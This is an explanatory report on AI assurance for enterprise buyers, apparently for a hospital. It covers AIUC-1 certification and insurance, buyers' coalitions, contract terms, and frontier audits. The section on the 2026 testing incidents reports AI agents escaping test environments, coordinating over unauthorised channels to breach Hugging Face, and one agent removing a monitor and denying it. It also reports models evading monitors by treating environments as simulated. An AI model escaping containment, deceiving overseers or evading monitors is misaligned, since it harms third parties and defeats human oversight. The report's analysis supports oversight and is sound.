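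Requirement F002 covers catastrophic misuse, meaning help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The main evidence it calls for is the model developer's own test results for these capabilities and for its safeguards. Customers might want to require such testing, but F002 only requires the software firm to obtain the results. It does not specify how hard the developer's testers must try, require an outsider to repeat the tests, or set a result at which the developer must withhold the model. F001, on cyberattacks, works the same way.

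F002 might still have some effect, because a developer that refused to share any test results would make it harder for its customers to get certified and give them a reason to complain. But a developer that already publishes a summary of its tests with each model could give every customer that summary without changing its practices.

Under another requirement, E006, the software firm must vet its model suppliers. The suggested criteria are data handling, protection of personal information, security and legal compliance. They do not include isolating test environments or monitoring unreleased models, though a careful firm could ask about these under "security".

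AIUC-1 mostly deals with the deployment of an AI agent. AIUC distinguishes the review of each deployment from "upstream" measures, such as consistent disclosures by model providers, notice of changes and pooled assurance, and says neither replaces the other. It does not claim that certifying an agent is enough to establish whether the underlying model's developer is careful.

### A tester that also sells insurance

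ElevenLabs (2026) announced in February that it was the first company with an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. The policy covers the actions of voice agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. AIUC's founder, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that vendors whose systems pass the audit could get better terms, much as drivers pay less to insure a car with airbags.

A discount on insurance might not be enough to persuade vendors to get certified. For example, if a hypothetical vendor paid $200,000 a year for cover and a certificate reduced that by 15%, it would save $30,000, less than the cost of a $100,000 programme of tests and audits. Vendors would have a much stronger reason to get certified if insurers refused to cover uncertified agents and customers refused to buy uninsured ones.

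AIUC has several roles that could conflict. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The vendor chooses which agent to certify and which auditor to hire. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

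AIUC's founders reply that they lose money if certified agents cause insured losses. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* says the losses reduce AIUC's commission. This is an advantage over an ordinary SOC 2 auditor, who does not share the cost when a client suffers a breach. But when a company earns a commission, other insurers usually bear most of the losses, and AIUC loses nothing on insurance when a vendor gets the certificate without buying a policy. The hospital should therefore ask whether the vendor bought the insurance, how much it covers, and who pays the claims.

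Even an insurer that covers every loss has a limited financial interest in preventing disasters, because it pays only up to the policy's limit. Suppose the limit is $50 million, and a safety process halves the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The process reduces expected losses by $5 million a year, but it saves the insurer only 0.0005 × $50 million = $25,000. Like the hospital, the insurer bears only a tiny share of the harm, so it has no financial reason to offer a discount larger than $25,000 a year.

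AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance and says that relying on a few providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". This risk applies to AIUC itself, which runs the technical tests for AIUC-1 certificates. If its tests miss a flaw, every certified agent could have it.

When the hospital reviews a certificate, it should check that the audit covered the agent, model version, tools and data it will use. Zeltser also recommends asking for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He advises looking closely at the tests behind the safety and society requirements, some of which a vendor can satisfy with documents alone.

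### What cyber insurance suggests

The main precedent for using insurance in this way is cybersecurity. An Observer article argues that insurers made multi-factor authentication a condition of cover, and that companies adopted it to stay insured. This is plausible, but the article gives no figures, and companies had other reasons to adopt multi-factor authentication at the time, including a wave of ransomware attacks.

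In *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (2021), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan concluded that insurance had improved security less than policymakers and businesses might hope. Insurers that compete for customers have a reason to keep their requirements light, and they often lack the data to know which precautions reduce losses. Insurers tightened their requirements around the time of the study, after heavy ransomware losses, so the study may have missed part of the effect.

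Insurers also rely on customers' signed statements. In 2022, the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The company had signed a statement that it used multi-factor authentication, but Travelers alleged that a ransomware attack had revealed the company used it only to protect its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. An insurer can therefore punish a false attestation severely, by refusing to pay when the customer most needs the money. But it may not check whether the statement is true until the customer files a claim, after the harm has happened.

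Multi-factor authentication also suits insurers unusually well because nearly every company can use it and insurers see many claims that it might have prevented. Insurers have far less experience with AI agents, and they cannot wait for a series of biological attacks to learn which tests work.

Shared records of smaller failures could help. Since 2002, financial firms have pooled anonymised records of operational losses through ORX, an association they own, and its banking database now holds more than a million events. Observer proposes a similar pool for AI. AIUC proposes that companies also record near misses, including what failed, how long it took to notice, and which control limited the damage. Its definition of an incident covers the development of AI as well as its use, so an escape from a developer's test environment could count, and insurers could learn from it before anyone filed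 a claim. This would work only if developers contributed records from their own laboratories.

### PACT AI

PACT AI (the Partnership for Assurance, Credibility, and Trust on AI) has members closer to the hospital's position, including Denver Health, Mount Sinai Health System and the National Retail Federation. The coalition formed over 90 days, according to Lawfare. Denver Health (2026) describes its work as policy and advocacy, making AI assurance more professional, and growing the market for it.

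The coalition's executive director, Bri Treece, says in the same announcement that health systems should not each have to work out whether their AI functions as intended. Hospitals that use the same booking agent could share one thorough test, though each would still need to check its own permissions and data connections.

The founding members' announcements set out these aims but include no requirements for vendors. The retail federation NRF (2026) says membership gives retailers a voice in developing standards, which implies that much of the drafting is still to come. In October, Observer described the coalition as being at an early stage and said its value would depend on whether members adopt common requirements and stick to them.

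Some coalition members sell assurance. SolasAI, which makes AI risk-management software, is a founding member, according to MyChesCo's *SolasAI Joins Coalition to Set AI Assurance Standards*. The governance-software company Modulos (2026) is also a founding member, and the compliance firm 360 Advanced (2026) announced in November that it was joining. Buyers need these companies' expertise in carrying out checks. But the companies would profit from a larger assurance market even if the checks were easy to pass, so the coalition's buyers should have the final say on what vendors must prove.

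Two other groups formed in 2026. In January, the information company Thomson Reuters (2026) convened the Trust in AI Alliance, which aims to define shared principles for AI agents. The alliance includes Anthropic, OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses. It can draw on the developers' knowledge, but principles that developers help write may require little beyond what they already do. The AI Trust and Security Consortium is open to up to 50 security and technology leaders, who will write common controls and confidentially share accounts of incidents, according to Trust3 AI's *AI Trust and Security Consortium (AITSC) Launches to Set Peer-Defined Standards* (2026). If each group publishes its own list, vendors could again face many different demands.

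### Common contract terms and antitrust law

Observer's October piece proposes a more direct approach, in which the major banks, health systems and retailers would agree on minimum requirements with developers and insurers, then write them into their next round of AI contracts. Smaller customers would also benefit as vendors built their products to meet those terms. The proposal came days after about 400 scientists called for an international body to set containment standards, a process the writer expects to take a long time.

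The table lists the four minimum terms, with a way to extend each one to the developer's safety processes.

| Minimum term | For the buyer's own deployment | Extended to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent test results | Outside tests relevant to the intended use | Outside tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Evidence after an incident | Records of what the agent did | Records of serious incidents during training and testing |
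| Corrective action | The vendor repairs a control that failed | The developer repairs a failure of containment by a set date |
| Right to suspend use | The buyer can stop while the vendor fixes the problem | The buyer can also stop if the developer breaks its safety framework |

The contract term on evidence needs careful drafting. AIUC recommends relying on records of inputs, outputs, tool use, permissions and human approvals, and treating a model's explanation of its own behaviour as unverified. Observer adds that no agent should be able to alter the only authoritative record of what it did. AIUC-1 requires logs but lists protection against tampering as optional. Buyers should make that protection compulsory, especially since, according to 张, OpenAI has disclosed that one of its agents removed a monitoring system and denied doing so when an employee asked.

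Buyers who compete with each other also have to consider antitrust law. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competing banks that secretly agreed to hold down the price they pay for AI would almost certainly break it. Courts are more tolerant of technical standards and many joint purchasing arrangements, and usually weigh their benefits against the harm to competition. A published safety requirement that any developer can meet has a good chance of passing that test, but an agreement to boycott every developer that refuses to meet it is much riskier.

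A standards group can also break the law if some members use it to exclude a rival. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards association's meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit. The US Supreme Court held that the steel conduit makers were not immune from antitrust liability. If a large AI developer helped write buyers' minimum terms, a smaller rival might complain that the terms required an expensive process with little safety benefit.

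The safest approach is for the group to publish open criteria with a safety justification, avoid discussing prices, and let each member decide alone whether to adopt the criteria. But this weakens the threat to leave, because a developer that refuses to meet the criteria will know that the buyers haven't agreed to leave together. A law like DORA avoids this problem because banks that all insist on the same clause are following the law and don't need an agreement among themselves.

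## The 2026 testing incidents: what existing assurances would have shown a customer

Buyers' groups have drafted terms that would give customers evidence, repairs and a right to suspend use after an incident, but the terms are too new to have been applied to a real one. The assurances customers already had can be checked against incidents in 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems while the two companies were testing the models' hacking ability. Suppose the hospital had been buying from both developers that summer and had collected every document a careful customer could get.

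### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI tests a model's hacking ability with the usual safeguards switched off, so it relies on the test environment to contain the model. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents in one of these tests got into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, also contributed.

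The agents should have had no contact with each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel, and cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the later trouble did not grasp how much of this was going on.
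- **27 June:** A security monitor raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- **5 July:** After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it, and resumed the tests on 7 July.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.
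- **17 July:** OpenAI, which was a customer of Hugging Face, contacted the company to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 and 20 July:** Another alert led OpenAI to the agents' activity. It connected this to Hugging Face on the 20th, told the company that day, and told the public on the 21st.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI largely agrees, writing in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. The company already had software that reads models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but hadn't run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. It made this estimate after studying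 the incident closely, so the estimate probably overstates the software's performance.

### Anthropic's tests and an outside partner

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April. In the most serious incident, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.

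Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began, and had identified the three incidents by the 24th. It sent notice to the organisations on the 27th and published its account on the 30th. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

Irregular, an outside company that builds and helps run such tests, had supplied the environment. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company checked the connection properly beforehand or watched the runs as they happened. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, according to Anthropic's later alignment assessment, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to catch the problem.

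In April, Anthropic made hardening its defences a company-wide priority and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that this work left out evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. If the hospital had reviewed Anthropic's security in June, it could have been rightly impressed and still known nothing about the environment at Irregular.

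### What the hospital's file would have covered

Both developers were testing for dangerous capabilities, which is the first safety process the hospital might ask for. The test runs that caused the damage would have satisfied a clause that required only those tests. A customer that asks for the tests therefore also needs to ask how the developer contains them.

The table covers five assurances the hospital might have held. The last, a system card, is a developer's report on a model's test results and known faults, usually published at release. "Documented" means a published text or the developer's own account supports the point. "Inference" means the point is based on a reading of the published scope, because the full audit reports are not public.

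| Assurance | Did it cover the process that failed? | Had an outsider checked that process? | Remedy for the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure-development attestation (CISA's form) | Partly. The form covers separating and monitoring development environments (documented). A model-testing environment may or may not count (inference). | No, unless the vendor submitted an outside assessment instead (documented). | Probably none, since vendors addressed the form to federal agencies (inference). |
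| SOC 2 Type II report | Probably not. OpenAI's audits concern its business services (documented), and research tests seem to fall outside them (inference). | Accountants tested controls on those services (documented), but probably not on research tests (inference). | Probably none, because the report makes no promise about research tests (inference). |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Possibly. The standard covers the management of AI risks (documented), which could include a testing partner (inference). | A certifier samples records (documented), but may never have looked at these tests (inference). | Probably none. Neither developer's audit clause mentions the certificate (documented). |
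| Frontier safety framework | It covers the tests (documented), but says much less about containing them (inference). | Outsiders have tested Anthropic's models (documented), which is different from checking its test environments (inference). | None under the standard terms, which leave the framework out (documented for the terms, inference for the result). |
| System card | It covers test results and behaviour (documented), but probably not whether anyone had confirmed that the network was closed (inference). | Probably not (inference). | Probably none. OpenAI warrants that its services match their documentation (documented), but these were not services to customers (inference). |

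The SOC 2 row is a fairly safe inference. Anthropic says its evaluations ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to customer data or sensitive internal systems. That separation is good security, but it also means that an auditor hired to examine the protection of customer data would have had little reason to examine that infrastructure.

For the framework row, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and METR. An outside evaluator can soundly assess what a model can do without checking whether a different contractor has left a network connection open.

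The system cards came closest to describing the problem. Anthropic found that its models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. Earlier cards had reported milder forms of both faults. Claude Fable 5, for example, had talked itself into price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. A very attentive reader might have worried about how such a model would behave in a hacking test. But Anthropic says its own pre-release auditing did not warn it of misalignment this severe, so a hospital could hardly have predicted it from the published summary.

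There was probably no card for OpenAI's main model, because the company never intended to release it. A customer's assurances usually describe the product it buys, so they can easily miss a model that is not for sale, such as the one that did most of the harm in July.

Better drafting would have helped only somewhat. The earlier sample clause requires a person to review each alert about an unreleased model within 24 hours. OpenAI might well have complied with it, because responders did look into the alert of 27 June, but they made the wrong decision about what they found. OpenAI's new rule for its most severe alerts deals with this better, because responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. A customer could copy that rule into a contract and replace "expected" with "required".

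A European bank that used OpenAI's models for a critical function may have had the strongest remedy of any customer. It could have used its right under DORA to end the contract over weak risk management, citing evidence that OpenAI itself had published.

### Who had to be told, and when

Duties to give notice usually start when a company learns of an incident. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and Anthropic sent its notices about three days after identifying its cases. By that measure, both were reasonably prompt, even against the 72-hour limit in GSA's draft clause. Most of the delay came earlier, before the developers knew what their own models had done. Anthropic's earliest known incident happened in January, and the company found it in August.

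A contract could start the notice period sooner. If OpenAI had been required to notify customers within 72 hours of the alert on 27 June, they would have heard by 30 June, 11 days before the main intrusion. But they would have learned only that a hacking test had set off an alarm, and customers notified of every such alarm would soon start ignoring the notices. The administrator-level compromise that OpenAI confirmed on 5 July seems a more sensible trigger. Notice would then have been due by 8 July, still three days before the main intrusion.

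The hospital's standard terms would not have entitled it to notice of these events, so it would have found out from the news. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data, and Anthropic's duty to notify customers within 48 hours applies to breaches of their personal data.

OpenAI was slow to tell the Australian government about access to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Hugging Face detected its own intruder, but a public agency that doesn't notice one depends on the developer to tell it, and a notice clause in another customer's contract gives the agency no right to be told. Australia's data-breach law puts the main duty to warn people on the organisation that holds their information. If an intrusion exposed patients' records, the agency could have to warn patients about something that only the developer knew.

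The hospital could be in the same position, since it also has a patient portal. Its contract protects the data it sends to the developer, but may not cover a developer's model breaking into the hospital's other systems. A short clause could require the developer to tell the hospital, within a set number of hours, if it has reason to think one of its models has accessed any of the hospital's systems without permission. Because this clause would protect the hospital itself, it is one of the easier safety terms to justify to a finance department. The hospital should also ask the developer to keep the relevant records, because it may need them to work out which patients to contact.

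### What the developers changed

OpenAI stopped the hacking evaluation on 20 July. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model most responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning runs were still on hold, and that outside experts put the computing cost of the investigation at $4 million to $15 million. Many training and evaluation workloads for Astra, the more capable model OpenAI was preparing, also stayed paused until the company could move them to stricter environments.

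OpenAI is isolating its research networks and now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all evaluations and reinforcement learning where the model has tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor could check most of these measures. The measures did not prevent the escape on 20 September, which happened less than four weeks after OpenAI published its plan.

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and for several weeks it also paused its higher-risk training environments. It concluded that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since built a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape and alerts a person. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices:

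1. Run tests in a sealed environment with no internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
2. Have the model try to escape first, under close human supervision.
3. Confirm that the task has a solution, because agents that face an impossible task are more likely to look for one elsewhere.
4. State in the prompt which systems and actions are off limits.
5. Monitor the run live, and end it if the model goes outside those limits.

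This works like a flow-down clause, with Anthropic as the customer. The hospital could ask Anthropic to promise that every outside tester has accepted these terms and that someone at Anthropic checks whether they comply. The check matters more, because the July incidents happened because each company misunderstood what the other had set up.

### What customers asked for

Customers won a change from Anthropic that summer, but it concerned the 30-day usage logs they had objected to. On 1 September, the day after publishing its new practices for testers, Anthropic announced a system that keeps the logs in cloud storage the customer controls. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* attributes the change to customers' objections.

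Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says more than 100 customers helped design the system. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* says they included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as systemically important worldwide. A representative of "Wells", apparently the bank Wells Fargo, said the system gave it "exactly what we asked for". Anthropic's employees will not review the logs. Eligible customers have zero data retention on two recent models until the system is ready.

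This is good evidence that large customers can change how a developer runs a safety process when they care enough. It also fits the worry that they will use their power mainly to protect their own data. The customers' demand was reasonable, and Anthropic still operates the misuse detection. But the same banks could have asked for proof that Anthropic had sealed its test environments. There is no public sign that they asked for this proof or made it a condition of staying, though they may have done so privately.

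Lawyers told clients about the incidents. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* says that two disclosures in nine days show the risk is no longer hypothetical, though they don't establish an industry pattern. Such advice may influence contracts at the next renewal. No customer is publicly known to have enforced a safety term, claimed damages or left because of the incidents, and under the standard terms most would have had no safety term to enforce.

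### Whether voluntary disclosure was enough

An opponent of new contract terms could argue that the system worked without them. Anthropic searched its own records, found intrusions that the victims had missed, and told them within days. It began the search because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident. If contracts had attached heavy damages to every escape, both companies might have searched and published less. METR raises a similar concern, writing that it was conscious while drafting its report that it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in.

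This argument has some force, and it is a reason to penalise concealment more heavily than an incident that a developer reports promptly. But Anthropic's first review missed a set of test records that contained the January incident, and the company discovered this only while assembling material for METR. The prospect of outside review therefore led to a correction before METR had started work.

If a developer has had four incidents and its review has an independent 75% chance of catching each one, the chance that it catches all four is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. Customers would read a confidently worded report whether or not the review had missed any. The 75% is an illustration, although Anthropic's first search did find three of the four incidents now known.

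Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe, which is much stronger evidence. However, it used Claude to examine the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. In a separate test, Anthropic found that one set of its new monitors would have missed the incident it considers most worrying, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

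Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had said they thought they were in a simulation. It later decided it had relied too heavily on what the models said. A customer that finished its review in early August would have been left with the earlier, more reassuring explanation.

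An outside investigation may not solve these problems. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free computing credits to analyse the records. Few customers could use an audit right on that scale unless the developer supplied the computing power. The records were too extensive for people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. They said they could not rule out that it had misled them.

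OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says the company removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US plane crashes, and suggested that such access should be legally required after sufficiently severe incidents.

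The investigation's scope matters more to a customer than the redactions do. METR and OpenAI agreed to leave out whether the safeguards had been effective, how far the compromise had spread, and whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work. The hospital would need to know all three before deciding whether to renew. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, before starting work at OpenAI, METR had called for fuller investigations that would examine the causes in training and whether a developer's planned fixes would address them. METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information with the investigators.

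## Independent audits of frontier developers: the proposal and the first attempts

A customer deciding whether to renew would want a longer, broader check than METR's six days at OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes one, with four levels that differ in how much confidence they give.

The proposal defines a frontier AI audit as one in which an outside auditor verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep access to non-public information. In late 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access that any user can get, so their product tests were not audits under this definition.

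The proposed audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended model behavior, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

Some of the listed authors work for organisations, including METR and AIUC, that would get more business from such audits. Bri Treece, who runs the buyers' coalition PACT AI, is also listed. According to the paper, listed authors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

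### Why the audit covers the whole company

An auditor can reach a correct conclusion about one model and still mislead people about the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it can happen.

The auditor may examine the best-known product while the developer runs a riskier model internally, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack. The developer may also keep the same model but change what surrounds it, for instance by giving it a new tool or loosening a filter. Components that are safe separately can be dangerous together. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still contribute to the same harm when software has it work through a long series of steps. The developer may also protect its public API well but leave the weights exposed to theft.

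The auditor therefore has to look at the company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance. Hardware matters because training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power. If the auditor can account for how the developer's chips were used, an undisclosed training run will show up as a gap in that account. Governance includes who can stop a release and whether staff follow the written procedures, which the auditor can learn by interviewing them.

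### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues call their scale AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. The costs are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible? | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months with one system, through an API that lets the auditor switch safety filters off, plus some internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself | Yes, and a few examples exist | $300,000–$600,000 |
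| AAL-2, moderate | Months with one or more systems, including some of their internals; samples of logs, records of computing power, past incidents, staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | The authors expected it by mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years with full access to every model, and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Not yet; possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
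| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access, tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections, tests of the hardware | That nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Not yet; possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

The authors place the best current practice at AAL-1, which they recommend as the minimum for frontier AI. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They describe their dates for the top two levels as uncertain, and both dates assumed that significant investment would begin soon after January 2026.

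At the lower two levels, the auditor looks mainly for mistakes and carelessness. A company trying to deceive an AAL-1 auditor would probably succeed, and some professions would not call such a limited check an audit. At AAL-4, the auditor assumes the company will cheat whenever it can. The authors think governments might need that much assurance to verify an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety.

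Findings at any level can go out of date within days or weeks because developers change their systems often. Under the proposal, each audit would state the conditions it relies on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and would lapse when those conditions change. A SOC 2 report, by contrast, stays in the customer's file until the next one arrives, even if the developer has changed its systems since.

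### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer tells a hospital, "We test every model for dangerous capabilities before internal use," but the developer's staff used 40 models in the past year and two of them were not tested.

At AAL-1, the auditor reads the testing policy and spends a few weeks on one model. She can report that this model has test results and that her own tests found no serious problem. For the other 39 models, she has only the company's statements.

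**AAL-2:** The auditor gets testing logs and can compare the date of each test with the date when staff first used the model. If she picks 10 of the 40 models at random, the chance that she misses both untested ones is

(30 × 29) ÷ (40 × 39) ≈ 56%

She would do better to check the dates for all 40, which is quick, and rerun a sample of the tests. But if someone at the developer left the two untested models off the list, she will find 38 models with 38 tests and report that the claim is true.

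At **AAL-3**, the auditor builds her own list of models from records of computing power. If the records show heavy use that no listed model explains, she has the authority to ask what it was for and to keep asking. She still has to assume that nobody has tampered with the records.

**AAL-4:** The auditor no longer makes that assumption. Several independent teams check the hardware, visit data centres at short notice, and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing power.

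The word "every" makes this claim hard to verify because the auditor needs a complete list of models. The hospital might do better with a narrower statement, such as "Our staff tested the model you are buying on these dates, before anyone outside the research team used it." An AAL-2 auditor could verify most of this statement.

### What an auditor can audit against

An auditor can verify a claim about dates with records, but judging whether a developer's practices are good enough also requires a standard. Brundage and colleagues say that frontier AI has no agreed criteria that are detailed enough. Existing laws mostly require developers to have a safety policy, with few requirements for its content. For now, an auditor would have to rely heavily on each developer's own frontier safety framework.

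Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, measured how much AI developers commit to in these documents. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (fulfilled to the highest standard), and a firm commitment scored higher than a phrase like "we may consider". They weighted the criteria by importance and gave the four main areas equal weight.

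| Area | What it covers | Median | Best company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | Who decides, who can challenge them, who audits | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Risk identification | How the company looks for known and unknown dangers | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable and how the company measures it | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
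| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and checks that they work | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Overall | | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it adopted the best provision from any of the twelve frameworks for each criterion. The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark, since nuclear engineers have had decades to develop their practices. The gap between 18% and 54% is harder to excuse, because a typical company could triple its score by copying what other AI developers have already published.

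Some of the gaps would make auditing harder. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate, so an auditor would often have no limit to compare the actual risk with. A company that says only that it "may consider" pausing development meets that commitment whether or not it pauses. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, so an outside auditor could not expect to build on an internal team's work there.

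The study scores only documents, and it acknowledges that a careless company with a well-written framework will therefore outscore a careful one that writes little down. It gives the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (much the same as a system card) although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The study also scores whether a company has set a threshold, but not whether the threshold is low enough. SaferAI, the authors' employer, helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's top score is for a version of its policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

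An auditor does not have to wait for better frameworks before checking whether tests took place when the developer says they did.

### METR's reviews

METR has probably done more of this work than any other outside group, but it has been careful not to exaggerate its role. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes METR's early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots that lacked the formal arrangements and access commitments METR thought third-party evaluators should have.

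Brundage and colleagues count METR's October 2025 review of an Anthropic report among the first AAL-1 audits. The report covered the risk of sabotage, meaning that a model might deliberately undermine people's work. Its public version already contained much of the evidence that METR (2025) considered, including capability tests and observations of models in use.

METR saw more evidence in 2026. In March, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 to review (METR, 2026). In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risks of AI that automates research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the evidence it reviewed, including five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

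METR's updated review (2026) anticipated changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to its public report. This could be a good sign, because an audit should lead to corrections, but it could also mean that a company and its reviewer settle their differences in private. METR partly addressed this concern by publishing both the original and updated reviews, with an appendix on how they differ.

In a broader pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read those models' reasoning, and review non-public evidence about whether AI agents could cause harm inside the companies, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR could publish. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) notes that the companies had no right to approve the industry-wide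 report.

METR reports that one of its employees also spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. This is direct outside evidence about how Anthropic monitors its internal use of AI.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, and OpenAI promised to do something similar. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees now had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of Anthropic's models remain off limits.

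Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. These terms give METR more freedom to publish than Anthropic and OpenAI first wanted reviewers to have. Reuters had reported earlier that week that the two companies were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they were worried about trade secrets.

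Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

1. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
2. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
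3. The top tier adds access like an employee's. METR was the only member in October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

A customer told that "independent evaluators" have reviewed a model should ask which tier they were in. If a lowest-tier evaluator has published nothing, it may have found no problems, or Anthropic may have withheld approval to publish.

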